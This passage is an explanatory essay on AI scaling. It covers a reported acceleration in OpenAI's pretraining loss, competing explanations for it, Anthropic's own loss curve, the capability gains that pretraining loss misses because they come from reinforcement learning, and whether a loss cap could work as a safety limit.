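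Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Because the entropy cancels in these differences, excess risk fell at the same rates. If compute grew at a steady rate, Hoffmann's formula would predict smaller absolute improvements over time, since each tenfold increase in $N$ and $D$ removes a fixed *share* of each excess term.

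gw (2026) offers a fairly ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the delayed improvements then arrived together. Don't Worry About the Vase reports little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which is consistent with this explanation. If gw is right, the steep line partly reflects catching up and may not continue. The same post reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges the held-out set is small.

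The test code and the training text also come from different distributions. A developer could lower this loss by adding more code to the training mix, without improving the model's predictions of other text. The loss is a good estimate of risk on OpenAI's code, but other people may care about risk on different text.

Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own curve, in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, each company measures the loss on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. We should expect this of held-out loss, because each company's code has its own entropy. Subtracting the entropy from each curve would remove that part of the difference in levels, but nobody knows either entropy.

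### What pretraining loss leaves out

Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. The figures that oaoage reports from the post show how much pretraining loss omits. The right-hand column is a general index of capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
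|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss but scores below o1 and o3, two models that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

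Excess risk in pretraining can't account for these gains, because it is defined for one distribution of text and one loss. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for them, so the text it learns from changes as it improves, and the entropy of web text is no longer the relevant limit. One could define new versions of all three quantities for a fixed set of tasks, with the expected reward on a new task replacing population risk. Developers may reuse the same tasks many times, so a train-test gap could return, and it wouldn't show up in the pretraining loss.

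This affects the proposal to use the loss as a safety limit. Kaplan worries that a cap would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be riskier. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used models with public weights to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would hold, especially if a cap left later training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve.
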